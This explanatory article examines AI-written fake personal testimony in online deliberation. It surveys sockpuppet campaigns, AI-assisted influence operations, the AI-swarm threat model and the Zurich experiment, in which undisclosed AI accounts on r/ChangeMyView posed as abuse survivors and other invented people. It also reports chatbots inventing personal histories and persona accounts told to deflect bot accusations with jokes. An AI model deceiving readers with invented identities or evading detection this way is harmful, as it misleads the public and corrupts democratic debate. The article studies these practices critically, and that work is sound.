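# AI-Fabricated Personal Stories and Trust in Online Deliberation

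## What is synthetic personal testimony, and why do personal stories matter in online debate?

Synthetic personal testimony is a first-person account, written by an AI system, of an experience that nobody behind the account had. It matters most for online deliberation, public discussion on the internet where people give reasons and may change their minds. People in these discussions often offer their own experiences as evidence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such accounts in any number at almost no cost, and other participants usually have little besides the text to judge them by.

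Suppose a government is testing a rule in one region that stops disability payments to anyone who misses a reassessment appointment, and it wants to extend the rule to the whole country. In a forum argument about the plan, one commenter writes that the trial began in March. Another writes, "This happened to me. I was in hospital that day, and they stopped my money for eleven weeks."

Both comments are testimony in the broad sense philosophers use, which covers any statement offered to others as true. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony in this sense. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, gave the example of your own birthday, which you can know only with the help of others. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main positions on how a speaker's word alone can teach us anything. Only the hospital comment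 is first-person testimony, a statement of what the speaker has lived through, seen or done. If the patient never existed and a language model wrote the comment on someone's instruction, it is synthetic personal testimony.

Two older terms describe how such a comment may reach the thread. A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone else for their own ends. Astroturfing is a coordinated campaign made to look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. If a lobby group runs the hospital patient and thirty other commenters who all oppose the rule, the accounts are sockpuppets and the campaign is astroturfing. Neither practice requires AI or personal stories. *An Army of Me* (2017) suggested that people on question-and-answer sites may use sockpuppets mainly to vote up their own answers.

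### Four cases that look alike on the screen

A reader of the thread cannot tell from the hospital comment which of these situations produced it, unless somebody has attached a label.

| Case | Who words the account | Did anyone behind the account live it? | What readers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person lies | The person | No | Nothing |
| A person has AI word a true story | AI | Yes | Usually nothing |
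| An AI account invents a life | AI | No | Nothing |
| An openly labelled AI speaks as "I" | AI | No | That an AI wrote it |

Forums have always contained some lies, but a human liar has to make up each story and keep it consistent, which limits the number of false stories.

A true story worded by AI is still first-person testimony, because the person behind it had the experience. The patient may write badly in the language of the forum, or be too tired to write much, and may ask a chatbot to turn a few notes into a paragraph. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, describe AI-generated and AI-edited text as increasingly common in online discourse, so anyone who treats machine-polished prose as a sign of fraud will accuse many honest people. But a chatbot asked to make the story more moving may add a frightened child or an unpaid electricity bill, and those details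 are synthetic even if the hospital stay is real.

Synthetic personal testimony includes the stories an AI account tells about a life it has invented. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed comments from undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and some of these accounts invented lives in this way. The term also covers a false story that a real person gets from a chatbot and posts under their real name. Proof that the account holder is human would not expose that story, because only the experience is fabricated.

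A chatbot that is openly labelled as AI may still invent a personal history. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that chatbots made up a past for themselves, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup, on about 40% of turns when the user's messages invited that kind of exchange. A single instruction stopped this, and Chen does not present the figure as a rate for everyday use. Users who know they are talking to a chatbot can discount such a story, but if someone copies it into a forum without the label, it becomes synthetic personal testimony.

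### Five jobs of a personal story

If the hospital patient is real, the comment can serve at least five purposes in the argument about the rule.

- It shows that something can happen. If the minister has promised that nobody with a good excuse will lose money, one true case refutes the promise.
- It hints at how common the thing is. A reader who meets five such patients in one thread will suspect that there are many more.
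- It gives the speaker standing. Someone who went through the eleven weeks has a claim to be heard on the rule that a passing commenter lacks.
- It conveys what the situation is like: which bills come first, whom one has to ask for money, how long one waits on the telephone.
- It raises a reason that others can assess on its merits. The rule makes no exception for people in hospital, and anyone can read the rule and judge whether it should.

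The strongest experimental evidence concerns how personal stories affect respect for the speaker. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies. In most of them, people who read about or talked to a political opponent respected that opponent more, and rated them as more rational, if the opponent argued from experience rather than facts. Yet when 251 people were asked what would make them respect an opponent's view on a moral issue, 56% named facts and statistics and 21% named personal experience. Respect also depended on whose experience it was. In a test with 408 people, the average respect rating was 5.08 for an opponent who had suffered the harm in person, 4.66 for one whose friend or relative had suffered it, and 4.21 for one who had only read about it. People also doubted an opponent's experience less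 than an opponent's facts. The advantage held only in moral disagreements; when people disagreed about something like blenders, facts earned just as much respect.

In one of these studies, a research assistant posed as a passer-by in North Carolina and talked about guns with 153 people, using memorised prompts to argue against their views. Raters who did not know which prompts each person had heard judged that people treated the assistant with more respect when the prompts drew on personal experience, even though the listeners could not check whether the experiences were real.

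Kubin and colleagues did not examine persuasion, on which the evidence is less settled. On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to score how much each of 963,253 comments resembled a story. The comments date from 2013 to 2015, years before chatbots could have written them. After controlling for comment length and differences between authors, a comment one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta. Only about one comment in ninety earned a delta, so most stories still changed nobody's mind.

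Earlier analyses of the same forum had found a weak link or none. Nabhani and colleagues attribute the difference in part to the older practice of sorting comments into stories and non-stories, although story-likeness is a matter of degree. This cannot fully explain the difference, because their own yes-or-no version also shows a clear association. The data are observational, and people who have a story to tell may know more about the topic. Of the features the classifiers measured, curiosity was the most closely tied to a delta. Curiosity here means the degree to which a text holds back information about past events and leaves the reader wanting it. A capable writer can create that effect in an invented account.

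### Why Sanders and Young wanted stories in public debate

Political theorists were debating the role of personal stories long before AI could write them. Deliberative democracy is the view that citizens should settle disputes by offering one another reasoned arguments, and that this makes the outcome legitimate. In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) argued that this standard favors some people over others, because some have had far more practice at making a case in calm, general terms, and listeners take some speakers more seriously whatever they say. Sanders pointed to research on American juries, in which men talked more than women and higher-status jurors had more influence. As an alternative, Sanders proposed testimony, meaning that people tell their own stories from their own point of view, with no duty to look for common ground first. Philosophers would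 count this first-person testimony as one kind of testimony.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young kept more of the deliberative ideal and tried to widen it. Young's book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) adds greeting, rhetoric and narrative to argument as proper forms of political speech. Scudder (2015) groups the two writers together because both held that a debate which admits only rational argument favours those already in power. Young also argues, in the third chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy*, "Social Difference as a Political Resource", that people in different social positions learn different things about how their society works. The officials who drafted the reassessment rule, for example, may never have missed an appointment because they were in hospital. In Young's view, when people tell one another what they have learned, they correct the bias that arises if one group's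 partial view defines the problem, and the public can better foresee what a policy will do.

Critics such as Jean Elshtain and David Miller feared that a politics built on group experience would split the public into self-interested camps. Young replied that members of a social group share a position in society but need not share opinions or interests, and often don't. So the patient's account is evidence of what the rule does to someone in that position, but hardly any evidence of what disabled people in general want.

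Pottle takes the criticism further in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, arguing that when the concepts in common use mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, even perfectly fair rules of debate leave other people without an equal voice, because the words for their situation do not exist yet. Sharing stories is one way to develop those words. In the 1970s, women developed the concept of sexual harassment by comparing their experiences at work, and the law later adopted it.

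Sanders's case rests on equality and Young's largely on knowledge, and fabricated accounts damage both. An invented patient takes up attention in a debate meant to hear everyone, and adds a falsehood to what the public believes about the rule. Young anticipated deceit, and *Inclusion and Democracy* discusses manipulation right after narrative. It proposes more discussion as the remedy, so that other people can expose or correct what is false. This works for a bad argument, whose steps everyone can inspect, but much less well for the hospital comment, because nobody else in the thread was there.

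People who publicly share true stories of private suffering can be humiliated by the disclosure, and members of disadvantaged minorities are the most likely to be harmed in this way. Someone who runs an account for an invented patient gives up no privacy.

### The trouble with counting stories

The standard complaint against anecdotes is that they mislead people about how common something is. People judge this partly by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in 1973. A vivid case also tends to draw attention away from the statistics. Reading more carefully does not solve the problem, because the number of stories in a thread depends on who chooses to post. Suppose that 100,000 people are under the rule and a reader counts 20 stories from people who wrongly lost their money. If one in fifty of the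 people wronged posted, then 1,000 people wrongly lost their money, or 1%. If half of them posted, the number is 40, or 0.04%. The reader cannot tell from the thread what share posted.

A defender of stories can accept all of this and still reply that the complaint applies to only one of the five jobs stories do, and that official statistics have gaps too. An agency that does not record why people miss appointments cannot count those who were in hospital, and it may start recording the reasons only because someone complained in public. Kubin and colleagues suggest that people might share experiences early in a conversation, to build respect, and bring in facts when they discuss policy details.

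That defence assumes the twenty patients exist. Once language models can invent patients on request, a reader has reason to wonder how many of the twenty are real, and the problem is no longer only one of frequency. If many of the stories are fabricated, which of the five jobs can stories still do?

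## What have sockpuppet campaigns done, before and since generative AI?

Governments and companies ran large sockpuppet campaigns for years before chatbots could write for them. Investigators have reconstructed three in detail: one that the American broadband industry paid for, one from Russia and one from China. The organisers of each wanted to look like a crowd, and they mostly had their invented supporters post opinions and slogans, rarely personal stories.

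### Campaigns run by people

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, planned to repeal its net neutrality rules and asked the public for comments, as American agencies must. It received more than 22 million. Letitia James, the New York attorney general, investigated them and announced in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fakes, about 50 cents each. These counts come from *NY AG*, an Associated Press story in The Republic.

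The group had hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Nearly all of the firms instead "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to James's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The fake comments used the names and personal details of real people without their consent, as Law & Crime reported in *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) quotes a complaint from US senators among them that someone had misused their identities "to express viewpoints we do not hold". Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but James found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments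 in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

Most of the fake comments were stock text for or against the rules and described nothing that had happened to the person named. They didn't need personal stories because what mattered was how many there were. James concluded that many of them gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal. The FCC had announced its plan before it collected the comments, so the fakes cannot have caused the plan, but it is unknown whether they made the final vote easier.

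The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation with close links to the Russian government, put far more work into each identity. Its staff ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Troll Factories*, sorted the known accounts into five types. Right Trolls posed as anti-immigrant supporters of Donald Trump, and Left Trolls as left-wing Americans, often Black activists. The other three types were News Feeds, Hashtag Gamers and Fearmongers.

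In *Engaging with others*, Linvill and Warren then traced how the agency built up these characters. A new account first replied to prominent people in the circle it wanted to join. Over its first 1,000 tweets, replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of its output to under 5%, and it moved to a roughly equal mix of its own posts and retweets as its following grew. In the autumn of 2016 the Right and Left Trolls changed again, and retweets of outsiders made up more than 90% of their output. They boosted over 100,000 accounts this way, most of them small and unverified. The agency was now using its personas to make real Americans look more popular. A true, angry story from a real person could serve that purpose as well as an invented one, and only its apparent popularity would be false.

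Most of the Russian tweets attacked opponents or celebrated the group the persona claimed to belong to. But in *That Uplifting Tweet You Just Shared?*, Linvill and Warren also describe accounts such as "Melanie" and "Tyra" that won goodwill with cheerful posts, and others that used such goodwill to attack moderate politicians like Joe Biden. Melanie once told a joke as family news, saying that a cousin studying sociology had asked conservative Christians what they would do if their child turned out to be a homo sapiens, and that 55% said they would disown the child. The story was invented, but nobody offered it as evidence about a policy.

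China's version is older in style and much larger. Its nickname, the "50c party", comes from a rumour that the government pays people 50 Chinese cents (about 8 US cents) per post. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from a district propaganda office that contained 43,757 such posts. Government agencies had produced 99.3% of them, and the researchers found no sign of payment per post or automated posting. They estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. Some posts came from what they call ordinary accounts, where a real person, usually a government employee, mixed the directed posts with remarks about children, sport and pop stars. Others came from pseudonymous accounts that posted almost nothing else.

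About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as "I love China" or thanks to revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. A few came close to testimony, such as one from a poster grateful for a policy that had moved villagers out of mud-brick houses. The posts came in bursts, including 1,100 right after riots in Shanshan, and King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject when protest seemed likely. They did not measure what readers thought of the posts.

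They also checked whom Chinese internet users suspected. Of 128 posts by people accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65% argued a case or taunted foreign countries, which the real posts almost never did. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a marketing executive. People suspected those who argued with them and mistook the actual propaganda for harmless patriotism.

### What the Russian accounts changed

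Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tried to measure whether the Russian campaign changed people's views. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's list of the campaign's accounts to identify the Russian posts. They could then check whether the views of people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed more over the campaign.

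One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian posts. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the month before the vote, the average timeline held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

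Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, ideology, sense of how far apart the candidates stood, or vote. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists usually call small. They estimated by simulation that the effect on voting was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

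This is good evidence that the campaign did not shift many votes through Twitter, but it has limits. The study did not randomly assign exposure to the Russian posts, and people may not have read every post in their timelines. The researchers had to rely on Twitter's list of accounts, and the company has not publicly explained how it compiled the list. The study did not cover Facebook, images or hacked emails. Because the people who received the most posts were mostly convinced already, the result is weak evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided readers. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful".

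### What language models changed

An essay on the blog Schneier on Security (May 2021) pointed out that the net neutrality fakes were discovered because they were crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing ones in bulk. They were crude because convincing fakes were expensive. The broadband group paid 50 cents per comment, which bought a stolen name and some stock text, while the Russian agency had to pay staff to write its characters and keep them going for months.

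In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models that run on a good home computer can do that second kind of work. Olejnik gave four models eight political personas, each with its own ideology, style and tone, and had them reply to 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView. In half of the 11,520 replies, the model had to answer the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. The models stayed in character, and the choice of persona affected the text more than the choice of model. When they had to answer a counter-argument, they held to their ideology more firmly and became extreme more often. A version of one of the four models did all the scoring, so the scores may be generous. Olejnik did not measure persuasion. Still, the setup needs no account with an AI company, so no such company can ban its user.

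Generative AI has also made convincing wording easier to produce. Investigators used to catch fake accounts because they copied one another or misused slang. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, told the university's McCourt School of Public Policy that generative AI can write much more convincing language for a particular community. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes a simple case. Users with links to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments, which accounts with no visible tie to Rybar then posted on X and Telegram. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six posts from one batch, which appeared under six different names. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found that a Russia-linked propaganda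 site that took up AI could publish more without readers trusting it less.

Fake people can now also talk to one another and to real users. In a 2025 operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review, one account posted a comment and others from the same network replied, to imitate a spontaneous discussion. On one TikTok video about the closure of the US aid agency USAID, ChatGPT had written the channel's name, the subtitles and all the comments visible in OpenAI's screenshot.

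In April 2025, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that a firm selling political influence had used Claude to decide whether each of more than 100 personas should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The firm's operators also told the accounts to respond with jokes when accused of being bots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to someone who had moved to another company's model after OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts in 2024.

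According to a Lawfare podcast, leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of its targets and generates durable personas. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported from the same leak that the company seems to be using generative AI for influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. These internal documents describe what the company wants the system to do, and the system may do much less.

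These campaigns increasingly give their invented people backgrounds that suit the argument. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, workers, students and mothers to encourage an influencer who criticised the country. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. In another Chinese campaign, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", accounts posed as Americans from a range of backgrounds and blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills, Tom's Hardware reported. A fake American complaining about a household bill comes close to synthetic personal testimony, but the threat reports describe comments, cartoons and articles far more often than detailed personal histories. University of Zurich researchers ran the best-known AI accounts that invented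 whole lives inside a debate, as part of an experiment on r/ChangeMyView.

### How far the AI campaigns reached

Most of these campaigns reached hardly anyone. In 2025 an operation called High Five tried to flood Facebook comment sections with AI-written remarks on Philippine politics. None of the comments that OpenAI found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most drew none. OpenAI uses the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It placed High Five in Category 2 because the operation was active on several platforms but there was little sign that real people passed its content on. Data Center Bandwagon got virtually no authentic engagement, and a related Chinese campaign on technology and tariffs, which OpenAI put in Category 1, did no better. According to OpenAI, Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write comments for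 Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn also seem to have had fairly small audiences.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, gave the likely reason in 2024. He said AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not put their posts in front of people in a way that seems credible, LAist reported. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, later told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV.

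Operators know about the problem and try to reach audiences that others have built. In October 2026 OpenAI shut down "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that combined mass commenting with nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Russian operation Doppelgänger used a cruder method in the same month. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes more than 50 accounts that posed as Israelis and French voters. Over 1,000 other accounts spread their posts in busy conversations under posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, making an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. The individual posts still drew little authentic engagement. Each persona posted only once, so none had a posting history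 to make it believable.

These figures probably understate what is going on. They cover operators who were caught, mostly because they used a commercial model whose owner could read their prompts. An operator with Olejnik's setup would leave no such trace. One ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the chatbot refused. The same user had it edit status reports on a wider effort to suppress dissent, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned of that effort only because the user asked for those edits. Likes and replies also undercount readers, since most people who read a thread do neither.

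In October 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) described Iranian and Russian propagandists using Claude. It was still unclear then whether sockpuppet campaigns change anyone's mind.

### The argument about false consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make the most developed case for worry in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. They accept that the Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The harm they put first does not depend on any single post being persuasive.

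A swarm posts the same view in largely unrelated communities, in a voice that fits each, and adds likes. Readers then see agreement among many people who appear to have reached it separately. Schroeder and colleagues hold that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. If the agreement were real, it would be some evidence for the view, because a crowd's judgement can beat an expert's when its members judge independently. But if one operator invented all twenty patients in the thread about disability payments, they amount to a single source, and a reader who takes them for twenty will be far too confident. Readers who repeat the claim make the crowd look larger still.

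In a 2025 draft of their paper, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that the Russian agency failed because human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited its reach, and that language models remove those limits. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that AI can help overcome the limits of human-run systems, and they called the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and moderators behave.

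The softer wording is wise, because cost explains only part of the Russian failure. Eady and colleagues found that the posts reached a handful of people, most of whom already agreed, and that posts from news outlets and politicians outnumbered those from the Russian accounts by about 35 to one. Cheaper writing does not obviously solve any of these problems. Schroeder and colleagues reply that agents could map social networks, find the communities worth joining and test which messages work. Some of this is already happening, and the rest is prediction.

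| Feature of a swarm | Seen in a real campaign | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | One firm ran more than 100 personas through Claude | Thousands that settle into communities for years |
| Shared aim, varied wording | Six X accounts posted from one batch of comments | Agents that work out a strategy among themselves |
| Adapting to responses | Claude chose which posts a persona should answer | Millions of small live experiments on readers |
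| Little supervision | Operators automated logins but still wrote prompts | Campaigns that run with almost no staff |
| Several platforms | Russian operators had comments posted on five services | Nothing further |

There is less evidence about these campaigns' effects than about their methods. None of the AI campaigns described here has produced a measured shift in public opinion. But the study that best supports scepticism did not test the claim about consensus. Eady and colleagues recorded respondents' own views, their votes and how far apart they placed the candidates. They did not ask what respondents thought other Americans believed, which is the belief that a crowd of fake accounts would change first.

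A national election is close to the worst setting for an operator with a few thousand fake accounts, because readers' timelines are already full of other political material. By contrast, if a small forum thread about disability payments has forty comments, an operator who adds ten from invented patients has written a fifth of what a reader sees, and needs no distribution network because the readers are already there. The High Five comments suggest that appearing in a comment section is not enough to get replies. They don't show whether people who scrolled past came away thinking that a view was more common than it is. A researcher could test this by asking readers to estimate how many people share an opinion, before and after they read a thread with a known number of fakes.

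## Do invented personal stories change minds, and do readers notice?

In the best-known field experiment on AI persuasion, undisclosed AI accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and many of the accounts told invented life stories. The experiment cannot show whether the stories were the reason. Other studies suggest that sharing personal experience earns a speaker respect, while factual claims do more to change opinions. In most tests, readers could not tell AI-written text from human writing.

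### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

A team at the University of Zurich ran the accounts on r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, between November 2024 and March 2025. The team used the subreddit's existing system of deltas to measure persuasion. It described its method and results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, but withheld its members' names.

Each new post went through the same steps:

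1. A model with web search discarded the post if a good answer required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
3. In the Personalization condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
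4. Language models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament and picked a winner.
6. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, usually about 15 minutes.

A researcher read every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted. The team commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, leaving a sample of 478.

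| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and five guesses about its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | The post; the team had trained the model on past comments that won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2–3% |

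Guesses about the author added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The model trained on the forum's successful comments did worst of the three. The team also compared the accounts with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The Personalization rate was higher than that of 99% of these users and 98% of the experts among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas.

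In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the prompts the team had planned to use. One prompt ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events", but its next sentence let the model "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". These instructions conflict whenever someone offers experience as evidence. If an invented patient writes that a hospital stay cost them eleven weeks of disability payments, that is a lie about a real event.

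The models used this permission to invent detailed personal histories. In one comment that Willison reproduced, a model posed as a centrist with a Hispanic wife and described how her parents had come from El Salvador and how her relatives voted. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* printed comments by a supposed worker at a domestic violence shelter and by a supposed man who said an older woman had abused him when he was 15. In the second, the supposed survivor conceded several points to the original poster and played down his own suffering, as a real survivor might. Another account posed as a former surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

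### Disclosure, reaction and withdrawal

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. In their announcement, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, the moderators wrote that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They objected to the profiling of users and to the invented identities, which included a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. They also complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

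The profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model therefore did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. SWI swissinfo.ch later reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible legal violations.

The team replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks "minimal" and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and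 the team did not follow the part about the rules.

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Within days the researchers decided not to publish, so the extended abstract is their only account of the results, and other researchers cannot check it against the full data.

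The moderators argued that the experiment had shown nothing new. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That method can compare the quality of arguments, but it cannot measure how people respond to a stranger's life story when they believe the stranger exists, which was the part of the Zurich design that caused the outrage.

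### What the accounts wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments in an archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The account claimed an identity, such as a nationality, a profession or survivor status, in 42.9% of the comments. It appealed to experience in 64.7% and to outside sources, such as studies and laws, in 74.8%.

A language model, Llama 3.3, did the coding. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. For appeals to experience, they relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on the same kind of text. Their instructions defined such an appeal as a first-person claim about lived experience, but some of their printed examples do not fit. One argues that schools need detention to keep order, and another compares a 25-year-old who lacks life skills with a ten-year-old. Both examples break off before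 the comment ends, so a personal claim may follow, but the 64.7% could easily be too high.

The 42.9% figure is more reliable, but it isn't the share of comments with an invented story either. An account that writes "I work in tech" claims an identity without describing an event. A comment can also draw on invented experience without claiming much of an identity, as when an account says it has met construction workers who understand social issues better than political analysts do.

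Jaidka and Ahmed also counted reasoning errors and found that about a fifth of the comments generalised from a handful of cases to a whole population. The coding instructions excluded anecdotes that made no claim about how common something was, so these comments used invented or selected cases to make a point about frequency. The hospital patient's comment would do the same if it went on to say that this happens to people all the time.

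Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies which found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority, and those that do mostly appeal to experience. Nearly all the AI comments claimed some authority. They referred to experience far more often than humans do, and to outside sources even more often. However, the human figures come from other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison within the same threads.

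### Why the stories may not explain the result

Jaidka and Ahmed counted tactics and did not test whether comments with a claimed identity won more deltas. The archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody outside the team can compare the conditions.

More than 42% of the comments claimed an identity. If the three conditions were about equal in size, Personalization supplied only about a third of the comments, so at least some of the invented identities must have appeared in the other conditions. If they had appeared only in Personalization, as The Decoder suggested, the stories would have had almost no effect, because the Generic condition did nearly as well. The team never tested the stories' effect by running the same models on the same posts, with permission to invent a persona in only half the cases.

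Willison raised a related objection two days after his first post. The experiment compared AI accounts that were free to lie about themselves with people who mostly were not, so its result might mean only that anyone who invents a convenient past does better than an honest debater. To separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of lying, researchers would also need to test human commenters who are allowed to invent stories and AI accounts that are not.

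Another weakness is that the team dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because they had disappeared. If people who kept their opinions deleted their posts more often than people who changed them, the published rates are too high. Assuming three groups of equal size, the rates in the abstract imply about 70 deltas among the 478 remaining posts. If every deleted post had been a failure, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The Decoder's totals for the whole operation, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a rate of just under 8%. Both figures are still more than double the human rate, so the deletions probably don't explain the whole advantage, but they could explain a large part of it.

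The human baseline is also flawed because it was not a randomised group. It included direct replies from anyone who chose to comment on a post, even those who wrote a quick line. A human commenter usually writes one draft, while the software chose among 16. The team checked that quick replies, topics and reading difficulty did not explain the difference, but it could not make the two sets of commenters alike in effort or motivation.

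A delta can also reflect only a small change of mind. In a human discussion that the team reproduced as an example, one poster awarded a delta for factors they had "previously ignored", without abandoning their proposal. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so they are probably easier to persuade than the average reader. The team did not check later whether they still held the new view.

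### Stories against facts

Kubin and colleagues' 2021 studies found that people respect opponents more when those opponents argue from personal experience, but the studies did not measure persuasion. Later studies have mostly treated respect and persuasion separately.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment with AI-written stories about a local policy decision. Readers respected and trusted stories grounded in experience more than stories that consisted mostly of opinions. Stories that mixed the two gained respect but not trust, and many readers suspected that an AI had written them. Several readers were upset when the researchers told them it had, but people who encountered the stories in the real civic process mostly accepted them. Readers therefore still seem to respect stories grounded in experience when an AI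 writes them. However, these were stories that AI helped compose for a community, and the experiment did not test whether they changed anyone's view of the policy.

Facts have worked best in tests of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 91,000 conversations in which chatbots tried to change people's political views. The researchers randomly gave the chatbots one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts and evidence, and compared each with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling chatbots to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. The researchers concluded that filling a conversation with apparent evidence worked better than the other psychological strategies.

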